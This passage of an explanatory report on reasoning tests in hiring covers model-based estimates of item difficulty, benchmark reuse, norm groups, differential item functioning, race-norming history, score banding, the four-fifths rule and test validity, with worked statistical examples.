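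But models and people don't necessarily find the same notation hard. A person who had never studied logic would probably understand much more of the CLIF example than of the TFL+ one, yet the model's accuracy on the two notations differed by only seven points. In the companion study, which used longer problems, a smaller version of Flan-T5 scored almost three times as high in TFL+ as in English, though few graduate applicants would find −(+H0−+H0) easier than a sentence. The larger version did clearly better in English. Abi Akl and colleagues suggest that the small model learned TFL+ well because its syntax is simple and the plus and minus signs were already familiar from training.

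Neither study tested people, and both used small models. Stronger models can handle formal notation very well. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on proofs in deliberately simple formal notation. On one proof-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%. The researchers also used the models' answers to analyse how difficult the tasks were. That is a sensible way to compare models, but most applicants would have to learn the notation first, and an employer can't work out from the models' results how long that would take.

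### Reusing AI benchmarks as tests for people

AI benchmarks contain thousands of reasoning questions with answers, so a test maker who is short of items might be tempted to use them. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 7,000 questions. Each question gives premises and asks whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. The premises are deliberately strange, for instance linking barking dogs to the phosphorus in fertilizers, so that general knowledge doesn't help.

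The human baseline comes from 18 people recruited online, who answered seven questions each. They averaged 73%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 80%, while GPT-5.5 scored 88.8%. Three people answered each of six question sets, so 42 questions have three human answers each. Three answers are too few to calibrate an item, because the only possible results are none, one, two or three right. The other 6,958 questions have no human answers from this study.

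A test maker might instead rank the questions by how many logical steps they need. Models generally do worse as the number of steps grows. The people got 78% right on one-step questions, 56% on two-step questions and 83% on seven-step questions. These results give no reason to assume that longer questions are harder for people, though they could be, because there were only 18 answers for each length and the standard error is around ten percentage points.

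The questions also contain clues to their answers. The statement or its opposite appears in the premises when the right answer is "true" or "false", but usually not when it is "uncertain". Chen and colleagues found that a rule based on surface clues like this gets 79.6% of the questions right without any reasoning, which is better than the average person did. Researchers can allow for this flaw when they compare models, but a coached applicant could use it to get a job interview.

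Other benchmarks also have little human data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that people averaged 81% on matrix puzzles shown as pictures. On matrices made from text symbols, they averaged 43% when the items were multiple-choice and 44% when they had to write the answer, with nine people in each trial. The text puzzles were not text versions of the picture puzzles, so it's unclear how much of the drop was due to the format.

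### What an error of one logit does

Suppose an AI model underestimates every item's difficulty by one logit. If all applicants take the same fixed test, their ranks don't change, because the software can rank them by the number of right answers without using the difficulties. Under the Rasch model, this remains true even if the errors are larger for some items than for others.

The error matters when the cut score represents a fixed level of ability. Suppose a firm uses 20 items with a true difficulty of 0 and wants people with an ability of at least 0.62 logits, the level at which people average 13 right answers. If the firm thinks the items have a difficulty of −1, it will expect people at that level to average nearly 17 and set the cut score at 17. Someone at that level then has only about a 4% chance of passing, compared with about 60% if the cut score were 13.

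Errors in estimated difficulty also matter when applicants get different items. If Leila and another applicant take equally hard versions of a test, but a model underestimates the difficulty of Leila's by one logit while the other is calibrated correctly, her 12 right answers will count like about 7 of the other applicant's.

Random errors do less damage because they partly cancel out. If each item's difficulty is off by about one logit in a random direction, the average difficulty of a 20-item test is off by about 0.22 logits, and the difference in average difficulty between two such tests is off by about 0.32. Near the middle of the scale, an error of 0.32 logits still shifts a score by one or two marks, and Leila missed the cut by one mark.

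An adaptive test uses estimated item difficulties both to choose items and to score answers. If some new items are harder than estimated, an applicant who gets several of them will make more mistakes than expected. The software will then underestimate the applicant's ability and switch to easier items. Later right answers can reduce the error, but the earlier answers are still scored with the wrong difficulties.

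The most worrying errors affect only some applicants. Suppose an item that uses an arrow has a difficulty of 0 logits for most people but 1 logit for newcomers to the notation. If one person in ten in a human trial is a newcomer, the estimated difficulty will rise by only about 0.1 logits. In a trial with models that all know the arrow, it won't rise at all. Even with a better overall estimate, newcomers would still lose marks on a fixed test.

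### Where model estimates can help

The best argument for using models is that test makers often have little better to go on before trying items on people. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which experts' estimates of difficulty agreed only moderately with people's results. They also point out that language models learn from human writing and share some human habits of reasoning, such as letting an argument's content affect their judgement of its logic. The better simulations already rank some kinds of maths items quite accurately, at a tiny fraction of the cost of recruiting people.

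Even researchers who favour simulation recommend it as an addition to human trials. Acquaye and colleagues see it as a way to screen drafts. If a firm has 200 new items and can try only 60 on people, a model could help remove those that look far too easy or far too hard. The human trial would then correct the difficulty estimates for the remaining items. But it couldn't recover good items that the model had rejected, and a model that handles symbols easily might leave too many symbol-heavy items in the pool.

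A model's estimate of an item's difficulty can also serve as a starting point, which is then revised using people's answers. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work on using information about items in this way to make calibration more precise when few people have answered them. The benefit shrinks as answers accumulate. With 400 people, the standard error is about 0.1 logits, so a model's estimate that is typically off by one logit adds almost nothing.

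Zhou and colleagues also propose simulating people with rare combinations of skills and flagging items that seem unusually hard for them. An ordinary human trial might include only two or three such people. A flag could help a test maker decide whom to recruit, though it wouldn't prove that the item was unfair. For an item with an arrow, the test maker would recruit more people who have never studied logic.

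## Norm groups and tests for biased items

Even with well-calibrated items, the firm doesn't know whether a score of 12 out of 20 is good. Employers usually judge this from a percentile, roughly the share of a norm group that scored lower.

### From raw score to percentile

Suppose Leila scored 12 on a test that 1,000 earlier applicants took, and 550 of them scored below 12 and 100 scored exactly 12. Her percentile is 55 if the publisher counts only the people below her, 65 if it also counts the ties, and 60 if it counts half the ties. On a short test with many ties, the choice of rule can decide who passes.

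The choice of norm group matters more. The averages in this table are invented. The percentiles are based on a bell-shaped distribution of scores with a standard deviation of four marks, and they count half of the tied scores as lower.

| Norm group | Average score | Percentile for 12 | Percentile for 13 | Score at the 60th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 9 | 77 | 84 | 10 |
| All applicants | 11 | 60 | 69 | 12 |
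| Graduates | 13 | 40 | 50 | 14 |

If the firm requires the 60th percentile, Leila's same 12 answers pass when compared with the public or all applicants but fail when compared with graduates. Her rank among this year's applicants doesn't change with the comparison group, as long as the firm uses the same group for everyone.

A small norm group also makes percentiles imprecise. With 200 people, a percentile rank of 60 has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the true rank could easily be 54 or 66.

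### What a norm report should state

A test publisher should report who was in the norm group, how many people took the test, how it recruited them and whether they had a job at stake. The norms for the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), an American government test, came from people already working in the jobs concerned, although employment offices used the norms to judge applicants. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of a 1989 review of the test, questioned how representative those norm groups were.

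The report should also give the dates of testing. Scores on the UCAT's abstract reasoning section rose over ten years, so norms from the start of that period would have made later candidates look better than they were. The report should state the language of the test, how many people were reading it in their second language, the time limit, whether anyone supervised the session, and the device used. The device matters because a matrix that is clear on a laptop may be hard to make out on a phone.

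Publishers should also ask people in the norm group how often they have seen the format before. Suppose practice adds two marks, or half a standard deviation, and everyone in the norm group has practised. A newcomer of average ability would then score at the 31st percentile. An employer can't allow for this unless the publisher includes the group's experience with the format in the norm report.

### When AI may have answered the test

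Norms from unsupervised online tests may include people who had an AI model answer for them. The Institute of Student Employers found that 92% of employers suspected or confirmed misconduct, but this figure doesn't show how many applicants used AI this way, because an employer with 10,000 applicants may have suspected or caught only one.

Surveys of applicants give lower figures. *Candidate Generative AI Use in Pre‐Hire Employment Assessments* (2026) reports that fewer than 3% of 5,675 applicants in the third quarter of 2024 admitted using generative AI alone, while up to 19% said they had combined it with tools such as search engines. Reported use was higher among 3,356 applicants a year later. Applicants have a reason to hide their use, so the true rates are probably higher. Warning them about the consequences reduced reported use, but may also have made some users less willing to admit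 it.

Companies that sell tests have looked at behaviour instead. Podium's *Many cheat few succeed* describes more than 106,000 test sessions in six countries. About one in five unsupervised candidates showed signs consistent with attempted cheating, and about one in 20 gained a meaningful advantage. CodeSignal, which sells coding tests and cheating detection, found that score increases in 2025 were more than four times larger on unsupervised tests than on supervised ones. Both companies benefit if employers worry about cheating. Candidates may also have more time to copy on a coding test than on a quick logic test.

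The largest study of scores, Dabdoub and Pool's *Testing After ChatGPT*, compared applicants' scores on two cognitive tests and a personality test before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The changes were close to zero and inconsistent in direction. According to a summary by Deeper Signals, another test vendor, the data covered over a million applicants and the 27 months before and after the release. The summary also gives the researchers' explanation, which is that a strict time limit and questions shown one at a time make copying difficult. But the data must end by about February 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since then.

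Cheating can also change the top of the score range much more than the average. Suppose 5% of the norm group of all applicants above, whose average is 11, use AI to reach 18. The average rises by only about 0.35 marks, or 0.09 standard deviations. But the share scoring 18 or more nearly doubles, from about 5% to 10%, and half of those people have cheated. Leila would fall only from the 60th percentile to the 57th. The harm falls mainly on honest people near the top, where employers with many applicants per vacancy make their choices.

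Norms collected under supervision avoid this contamination, but they won't match applicants' test conditions if applicants take the test at home with help from an AI model. Publishers could retest a random sample of applicants under supervision and compare the two sets of scores. Some AI help would also remove an unfair penalty for not knowing the notation. A chatbot could have quickly told Leila what the arrow meant, and the firm could give everyone the same help by printing the explanation on the test.

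### Checking a single item

Norms apply to whole scores. To check individual items, test makers look for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when equally able people from different groups have different chances of answering correctly. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) traces the idea to a 1979 definition by Scheuneman. The broader requirement is measurement invariance, which *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) defines to mean that people with the same standing on the construct have the same distribution of responses, whatever their group.

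The usual check for biased items is the Mantel-Haenszel method, which statisticians developed in 1959 for studies of disease. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) sets out how to use it on test items. The method compares people from two groups who have the same total score. Suppose 100 people who know the arrow and 100 newcomers all scored 12, and 60 of the first group and 40 of the second got a particular item right. The odds of a right answer are 60/40, or 1.5, in the first group and 40/60, or about 0.67, in the second, so the odds ratio is 2.25.

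ETS converts this ratio into an index:

index = −2.35 × ln(odds ratio) = −2.35 × 0.811 = −1.9

A negative index means the item is harder for the group the test maker is concerned about. One logit equals 2.35 units on this scale (Winsteps, *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*), so an index of −1.9 corresponds to a familiarity penalty of about 0.8 logits.

A full analysis combines many score levels. At each level, A and B are the numbers of right and wrong answers from people who know the notation, C and D are the same counts for newcomers, and N is the total number of people.

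| Total score | Know the notation: right, wrong (A, B) | Newcomers: right, wrong (C, D) | A × D / N | B × C / N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20, 30 | 40, 110 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 60, 40 | 40, 60 | 18.0 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 120, 30 | 32, 18 | 10.8 | 4.8 |

The combined odds ratio is 2.12, the sum of the fourth column (39.8) divided by the sum of the fifth (18.8), which gives an index of −1.8. Without matching, the success rates are 67% and 37%, which would give an index of −2.8. Much of that raw difference comes from the newcomers' lower total scores.

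*A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) describes how ETS sorts items into three classes. Class A items have little or no DIF, meaning that the index is below 1.0 in absolute value or not significantly different from zero. Class C items have the most DIF, with an index that is at least 1.5 in absolute value and significantly greater than 1.0. All other items are class B. The index of −1.9 is large enough for class C, but with only 200 people its standard error is about 0.7, which is too large for the index to differ significantly from 1.0 in absolute value. Even with the 600 people in the table, the result is borderline. A firm that hires 30 trainees a year would have to pool several years of applicants or rely on the publisher's data.

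Real tests often show few large differences. In *Differential Item Functioning*, Briggs analyses a 31-item maths test that 755 female and 745 male students took. Twenty-eight items fell in class A, three in class B and none in class C. Two of the class B items were harder for female students than for male students with similar total scores, and the third was harder for male students.

An item with a large index can still be fair. Zieky's example is a question about breast cancer that female nurses find easier than male nurses with the same score do. It belongs in a nursing exam if every nurse should know the answer, but it might be unfair in a test of general knowledge.

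Test makers can reject good items if they compare groups' raw success rates instead of comparing candidates with similar knowledge. From 1985, under a legal settlement with the Golden Rule Insurance Company, an Illinois licensing exam favored items on which Black and White candidates' success rates differed by no more than about 15 percentage points. This rule did not account for differences in what candidates knew. The National Academies chapter reports that the gap in scores shrank only modestly.

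### What happens when every item uses the notation

Matching by total score works only if the total is a fair measure. Suppose all 20 items use arrows, and newcomers to the notation have a penalty of 0.8 logits on each. A newcomer whose ability is 0.6 logits above the items' difficulty averages 9 right answers, as does someone who knows the notation and whose ability is 0.2 logits below it. The method matches these two people, although the newcomer's reasoning ability is 0.8 logits higher. Both have a 45% chance on every item, so the odds ratio is 1 and the index is 0 throughout the test.

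Nobody can tell from the answers alone, however large the sample, whether newcomers reason less well or all the items are harder for them. Under the Rasch model, lowering every newcomer's ability by 0.8 logits has the same effect on their answers as making every item 0.8 logits harder for them. Wallin and Huang show that the same problem arises in more general models.

Tests for biased items miss some of the penalty even when only part of the test uses arrows. This table shows approximate results for 20 equally difficult items with a penalty of 0.8 logits on each arrow item.

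| Items with arrows | Index for arrow items | Index for worded items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 15 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0 | No worded items |

If a test has 15 arrow items and five worded items, the worded items appear to favour newcomers to the notation, although they are the only fair ones. A test maker who deleted them for showing differential item functioning (DIF) would keep only the unfair items.

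ETS tries to protect the total score by removing suspicious items before matching people on it. Zieky says confidence in the total also rests on other evidence of validity. Removing items works if most of the test is sound, but it could make the problem worse in the case with 15 arrow items. Newer statistical methods choose the scale on which the items' differences are smallest overall, which also assumes that most items are unaffected. Wallin and Huang list widespread DIF in one direction as an unsolved problem.

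Presenting the same inferences in words and in symbols avoids the problem. The firm could show each applicant ten of its 20 items, chosen at random, in words and the other ten in symbols. It could then compare newcomers' drop on the symbolic items with the drop among applicants who already know the arrow notation. About 200 newcomers would be plenty to detect an effect of 0.8 logits, because the standard error of their estimated drop would be below 0.1. The firm would have to ask applicants whether they had seen the notation before, since employers rarely record that. The comparison would not detect a penalty common to both forms, such as one caused by slow reading in a second language.

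The alternative is to match people on something outside the test, such as a work sample or a supervised test in another format. If newcomers did worse on every arrow item than other people with the same work-sample result, the notation would be a plausible cause. But outside measures have their own biases, and an imprecise one would leave real differences in ability between people with the same result.

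### Separate norms by race

Norms can also remove a gap between groups by comparing each person only with their own group. The US Employment Service did this with the GATB, which state employment offices used to refer job seekers to employers. In *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), the educational psychologist Linda Gottfredson writes that Black applicants averaged about one standard deviation below White applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. The service feared that this gap would discourage employers from using the test.

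From 1980, the U.S. Employment Service therefore produced separate percentile tables for Black applicants, Hispanic applicants and everyone else. For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th. Offices referred applicants to employers in order of percentile without saying which table they had used. The Justice Department threatened to sue for reverse discrimination, and in 1986 the service agreed to stop expanding the system until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed it.

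The committee found that the GATB predicted supervisors' ratings only modestly, with an average correlation of 0.30 after corrections. The committee illustrated the consequences with a study of 136 carpenters.

| Carpenters | Failed the test | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| White, good at the job | 11 | 60 |
| White, poor at the job | 11 | 9 |
| Black, good at the job | 8 | 8 |
| Black, poor at the job | 24 | 5 |

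Half of the good Black carpenters failed the test, compared with 15% of the good White carpenters. By that measure, the test looks unfair to Black workers. Among those who passed, however, 38% of Black carpenters were poor at the job, compared with 13% of White carpenters, so the test overestimated the Black carpenters in this group. An imperfect test generally can't be fair by both measures when the groups' averages differ.

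To compare policies, the committee assumed a gap of 0.9 standard deviations between the groups' average test scores and a correlation of 0.2 between scores and job performance within each group. If offices referred 20% of majority applicants, they would refer about 4% of minority applicants using raw scores and 20% using separate percentiles. Using separate percentiles instead of raw scores would reduce the overall correlation with performance only from 0.22 to 0.20. The committee judged the harm of using raw scores "out of all proportion to the gains" and recommended that some adjustment continue. It acknowledged that employers might wrongly assume that applicants from different groups with the same percentile had the same raw score or would perform equally well.

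It also considered adding (1 − r²) times the gap to each minority score, where r is the test's correlation with performance. With r at 0.3, the adjustment is 91% of the gap, so the result would be almost the same as with separate norms. The adjustment would be smaller if the test predicted performance better.

Gottfredson objected that the committee had presented a political choice as a scientific one. She pointed out that every Black and Hispanic applicant would receive the adjustment, and that it would most often benefit the higher scorers among them, not the low scorers whom the test had wrongly rejected. This is a strong objection to using race to correct individual errors. She also argued that any unbiased but imperfect test would fail the committee's standard whenever groups scored differently. This is mathematically true, but it doesn't settle which kind of fairness an employer should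 prefer. How much the adjustment would hurt employers depends on how selective they are. The committee noted that a small drop in correlation matters more when there are 10 or 20 viable candidates for each job.

Congress ended the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Gottfredson writes that the committee's idea of fairness had entered the legislative history of a civil rights bill that the president vetoed in 1990. The sponsors of the 1991 bill accepted a ban under public pressure, as they were trying to show that the bill did not require quotas. The law, in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), forbids employers to change applicants' results on employment tests, or use different cut scores for them, because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

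Education is not on that list, so the ban itself doesn't prevent a firm from using graduate norms. Separate norms by race would also have been a poor remedy for unfamiliar notation, because they would have raised the scores of Black applicants who had studied logic without helping White applicants who had never seen an arrow used as a logical symbol.

### Score banding

Score banding treats scores as ties when measurement error could easily explain the difference between them. A common formula for the width of a band is:

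width = 1.96 × standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

With a standard deviation of four marks and a reliability of 0.8, the band is just under five marks wide. If the best applicant scored 19, everyone from 15 to 19 would be in the top band, and the firm would choose among them using interviews or other evidence. Some employers move the band down as they hire the top scorers.

The main objection to score bands is that scores too close to distinguish reliably are not necessarily equal. With a reliability of 0.8, the best estimate of the real difference between people who scored 19 and 15 is 3.2 marks. Very wide bands discard most of the information in the test. The National Academies committee examined a rule under which offices referred people at random from everyone above a minimum score, in effect one very wide band. The correlation with performance fell from 0.22 to 0.13 or 0.09,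 depending on the minimum, and minority referrals did not increase much.

A score band applied the same way to everyone doesn't change anyone's score by race. But an employer who favored one racial group within the band could break another U.S. Code rule, which forbids making race a motivating factor in employment practices.

If Leila's firm extended a four-mark band below its cut score of 13, it would interview everyone who scored at least 9. That would make up for the roughly four marks that a newcomer to the notation can lose near the cut from a penalty of 0.8 logits. The firm would also interview people who knew the notation well and scored 9.

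## From a score gap to a gap in selection rates

Lowering the cutoff score from 13 to 9 would let through more people like Leila. It would also change how the pass rates of any two groups compare, and the firm can estimate the size of that change from the gap between the groups' average scores.

### From averages to pass rates

Suppose scores in two groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and one group's average is d standard deviations below the other's. Put the higher average at zero and the cut score at c, also in standard deviations. Then:

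pass rate of the higher-scoring group = 1 − Φ(c)

pass rate of the lower-scoring group = 1 − Φ(c + d)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. If half of the higher-scoring group passes, c is 0. Goldstein and colleagues found a gap of 0.42 for their novel test. With that gap, the lower-scoring group's pass rate is 1 − Φ(0.42), or 34%, about two-thirds of the higher-scoring group's rate. The table gives the lower-scoring group's pass rate for three gaps, with the ratio of the two rates in brackets.

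| Pass rate of higher-scoring group | Gap of 0.42 | Gap of 0.79 | Gap of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% (0.90) | 69% (0.76) | 61% (0.68) |
| 50% | 34% (0.67) | 21% (0.43) | 16% (0.32) |
| 10% | 4.4% (0.44) | 1.9% (0.19) | 1.1% (0.11) |

The ratio falls as the cut rises because raising the cut removes a larger proportion of the lower-scoring group's passers. On a bell curve, that proportion grows the higher the cut is relative to the group's average. Suppose the higher-scoring group at Leila's firm averages 13, the standard deviation is four marks and the gap is 0.42 standard deviations. A cut of 13 gives pass rates of 50% and 34%. A cut of 9 gives 84% and 72%, and the ratio rises to 0.85.

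These figures are sensitive to the assumption that both groups' scores are equally spread, especially at high cuts. If the lower-scoring group's standard deviation were 10% smaller, the ratio in the bottom row would drop from 0.44 to 0.29. Scores on a 20-item test are also too coarse to follow a smooth curve near the maximum.

### The four-fifths rule

American employers often compare pass rates with an 80% threshold from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, stress that this was only ever a rule of thumb for deciding which employers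 to look at. Some software developers nevertheless treat it as the legal definition of discrimination.

A small score gap can bring a test below the threshold. The gap needed is just over 0.25 standard deviations when half of the higher-scoring group passes, 0.12 when a tenth passes and 0.70 when nine-tenths pass.

The four-fifths rule can flag the test with the smaller score gap. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of White and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.81, so only the first employer falls below the rule's threshold of 0.8. But if scores follow bell curves, the first pair of rates implies a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations and the second a gap of about 0.67. The second employer also rejects Black applicants at nearly three times the rate of White applicants.

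Recruitment can also change the ratio, as acknowledged in the guidelines. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass, a ratio of 0.80. The employer then advertises more widely and attracts another 100 women, of whom 20 pass. Twenty more women have passed, but the pass rate for women has fallen to 30% and the ratio to 0.60.

The guidelines may soon be withdrawn. In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The government's personnel office, OPM (2026), then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, had sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review,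 the EEOC wrote in its summary that rescinding the guidelines would not affect how other agencies interpret them.

### How large the measured gaps are

The standard reference for ethnic gaps is a 2001 meta-analysis by Philip Roth and colleagues, *Ethnic group differences in cognitive ability in employment and educational settings*. It supported the traditional estimate of a Black-White gap of about one standard deviation, both on college admission tests and among corporate job applicants across all jobs. Among applicants for the same kind of job, the gap was smaller, at 0.86 standard deviations for simple jobs and 0.72 for moderately complex ones. People tend to apply for jobs that suit their schooling, which makes the applicants for any one job more alike. The within-job figures are therefore better for estimating a test's effect on an employer's own applicants. Hispanic-White gaps were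 somewhat smaller than Black-White gaps.

Paul Sackett and colleagues reported a Black–White gap of 0.79 in their 2022 review of selection methods, the same figure that Cuppello and colleagues cite for occupational samples. Newer tests can produce much smaller gaps, such as the 0.42 above. Leutner and colleagues found the smallest recent ethnic gap, 0.18, on their two games. Their applicants were mostly recent graduates outside the United States.

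Even that small gap would matter to a very selective employer. In the games study, the ratio of Black to White pass rates was 0.91. If the employer had raised the cut score until only 10% of White applicants passed, about 7% of Black applicants would have passed, and the ratio would have been about 0.72. So a vendor's claim that its test meets the four-fifths rule means little unless the vendor also reports the cut score it used.

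### Why gaps among staff look smaller

Many studies test people who already have the job so that researchers can compare their scores with their job performance. These studies understate the score gap among applicants if the employer hired people based on the ability being tested.

If the standardised gap is 1.0 and half of the higher-scoring group passes the cut, the people who pass average 0.80 in that group and 0.53 in the other, measured from the higher-scoring group's original average. The difference between the groups shrinks from 1.0 to 0.27. The spread of scores also shrinks, so researchers who tested only these people would report a standardised gap of about 0.5, half the true figure.

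The spread of scores shrinks more in the lower-scoring group. In this example, the standard deviation falls to 45% of its original size in that group and to 60% in the higher-scoring group, because the lower-scoring group's successful applicants are bunched more tightly above the cut. Buster, Robbins, Campion and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where a common cut score reduced the variation in Black applicants' scores more than in White applicants'.

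Selection by interview or by school grades would narrow the gap less, since these overlap only partly with the test.

### What a gap cannot reveal about its cause

Researchers dispute why these gaps exist. Proposed explanations include differences in schooling, income, health and experience with tests, as well as the content of the tests. A value of d does not distinguish between these explanations.

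In *The relationship between cognitive-ability saturation and subgroup mean differences across predictors*, Dahlke and Sackett (2017) compared many kinds of selection measure and found wider gaps on those more closely related to cognitive ability. The correlation between this closeness and the size of the gap was 0.84 for Black–White gaps and 0.95 for Hispanic–White gaps. These correlations help predict the gap on a new measure, but they don't explain why the gaps exist. Measures that track cognitive test scores closely may also share those tests' time pressure, reading load and school-like format, and the same pattern would appear if any of these lowered one group's scores more than another's.

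Unfamiliar notation, such as Leila's arrow, can create a score gap between two groups that reason equally well. Suppose 20% of one group and 40% of the other have never seen the notation. Near the cut score, a penalty of 0.8 logits lowers a newcomer's score by nearly four marks, or about one standard deviation. The second group's average is then about 0.2 standard deviations lower, and the totals would look much the same if that group reasoned slightly less well.

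If half of the people who know the arrow pass, the overall pass rates are 43% and 36%, a ratio of 0.84. The firm would meet the four-fifths rule even though its test penalises 40% of one group for something irrelevant. If only a tenth of them pass, the ratio is 0.78 and the firm would break the rule, although the test is equally unfair to each newcomer in both cases.

### When the rule and a significance test disagree

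The four-fifths rule considers only the ratio of the rates, while a significance test asks how easily chance could have produced the difference. One common test divides the difference in pass rates by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' pass rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the pass rate for both groups combined. If both groups had the same chance of passing, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

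| Applicants in each group | Pass rates | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 5.2 |
| 5,000 | 50% and 46% | 0.92 | 4.0 |

Raghavan and Kim use the first two rows, where 30% of men and 20% of women pass, to show why the ratio alone is not enough. At the smaller firm, three men and two women passed. If one more woman and one fewer man had passed, the result would have been reversed, and the firm would have broken the rule by disadvantaging men. The disparity at the larger firm is more convincing, but its z of 1.6 is still below the usual standard.

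In the last row, the employer comfortably meets the four-fifths rule, yet chance is a very poor explanation for the difference. Thomas (2009) gives an extreme example in which all 5,000 people in one group pass and 4,000 of the 5,000 in the other group pass. The ratio is exactly 0.80, so the employer meets the rule, but z is 33.

The four-fifths rule often produces false alarms in moderate samples. Suppose two groups of 100 each have a true pass rate of 20%. By a rough calculation, chance alone would put a particular group below four-fifths of the other's rate about one time in five. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (2006) also reports frequent false alarms in simulations with no underlying gap, and found that adding a significance test eliminated many of them. An earlier study, *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, found that the rule can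 lead to large errors in both directions.

But with the same 200 people and a real gap of 0.42, a significance test would miss the difference about half the time. A small employer could use an unfair test for years without a significant result in any single year, so pooling several years of applicants makes more sense than analyzing each year separately. For a very large employer, almost any difference will be significant, so the size of the gap is more informative than z.

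### Moving the test and changing its weight

If an applicant must clear fixed cut scores on both a test and an interview, the same people are hired whichever comes first. Order matters because it usually changes how high each cut score is set. An employer with thousands of applicants needs its first stage to reject most of them, and a reasoning test is a cheap way to do that.

Suppose the test has a gap of 0.79, the interview has a gap of 0.2, and scores on the two are unrelated within each group. The employer wants to hire 10% of the higher-scoring group.

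| Arrangement | Hired from higher-scoring group | Hired from other group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test first, passing 11%; interview then passes 90% | 10% | 1.9% | 0.19 |
| Interview first, passing 11%; test then passes 90% | 10% | 5.3% | 0.54 |

The stage pass rates are for the higher-scoring group. Using the test as a final minimum would nearly triple hiring from the lower-scoring group, although the ratio would remain well below 0.80. The simulations in the 2006 paper also suggest that employers using a cognitive test could expect to violate the rule about three-quarters of the time, even after adding a structured interview, in which everyone gets the same questions.

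An employer can instead combine the two scores. The gap in the total is the weighted sum of the separate gaps divided by the standard deviation of the total. If scores on the test and interview correlate at 0.2 within each group, giving them equal weight produces a gap of:

(0.79 + 0.20) / √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.2) = 0.64

The combined gap is noticeably larger than 0.50, the simple average of the two gaps. When the employer adds the two scores, their random variation partly cancels out, but the group differences accumulate. If half of the higher-scoring group passes, adding the interview to the test raises the ratio of selection rates only from 0.43 to 0.52. Giving the interview three times the test's weight reduces the gap to about 0.42 and raises the ratio to 0.68.

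A lenient early cut can also hide a disparity that appears later. Raghavan and Kim point out that software usually produces a range of scores, and somebody else sets the cutoff. An employer could pass 90% of applicants, record a ratio of 0.90 with a gap of 0.42, and then interview people in order of test score until it filled its posts. Few people from the lower-scoring group might get an interview. To find that out, the employer would have to compare the groups at every stage that used the scores.

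Firms can rarely afford to interview almost everyone first when each vacancy draws 141 applications. A firm could instead shorten the list with a different inexpensive measure, such as a short work sample, and use the reasoning test later with a lower cutoff score. Whether this produces better or worse hires depends on how well each measure predicts performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) emphasise this point in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, which re-examines earlier estimates.

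## How well reasoning tests predict job and study performance

A criterion study measures how well a reasoning test predicts job or study performance by comparing people's scores with their later performance, usually a supervisor's rating or course grades. The correlation between the two is called the validity coefficient.

If test scores and job performance have a correlation of 0.3, people who score one standard deviation above the mean on the test perform, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above the mean at work. The scores account for 9% of the variation in performance (0.3 squared).

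Suppose 1,000 people apply to Leila's firm and half of them pass. Call an applicant "good" if he or she would perform better than the typical applicant. If scores and performance follow bell curves, the firm can expect these results:

| Validity | Good performers among the 500 who pass | Good performers among the 500 who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.22 | 285 | 215 |
| 0.31 | 300 | 200 |
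| 0.51 | 335 | 165 |

The last three values are published estimates for general mental ability tests, which rely heavily on reasoning items. At a validity of 0.31, the firm hires 50 more good performers than it would by drawing lots, but it rejects 200 other good performers. The test is more useful to the firm when the cut is stricter. Among the top 100 scorers, about 65 would be good performers if the validity were 0.22, 71 if it were 0.31 and 84 if it were 0.51. At 0.31, though, nearly half of the 900 people the firm rejected would also have been good performers.

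### Correcting the raw correlation

Supervisors often disagree about the same employee, which makes any real link between test scores and performance look weaker. Researchers correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. Sackett and colleagues cite average reliabilities of 0.61 for ratings of non-managers and 0.46 for ratings of managers. A lower reliability produces a larger correction, so the higher figure gives a more cautious estimate.

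Researchers also have ratings only for people who got the job, whose scores are usually less spread out than applicants' scores. This range restriction lowers the correlation. The simplest correction is:

corrected r = r × U / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))
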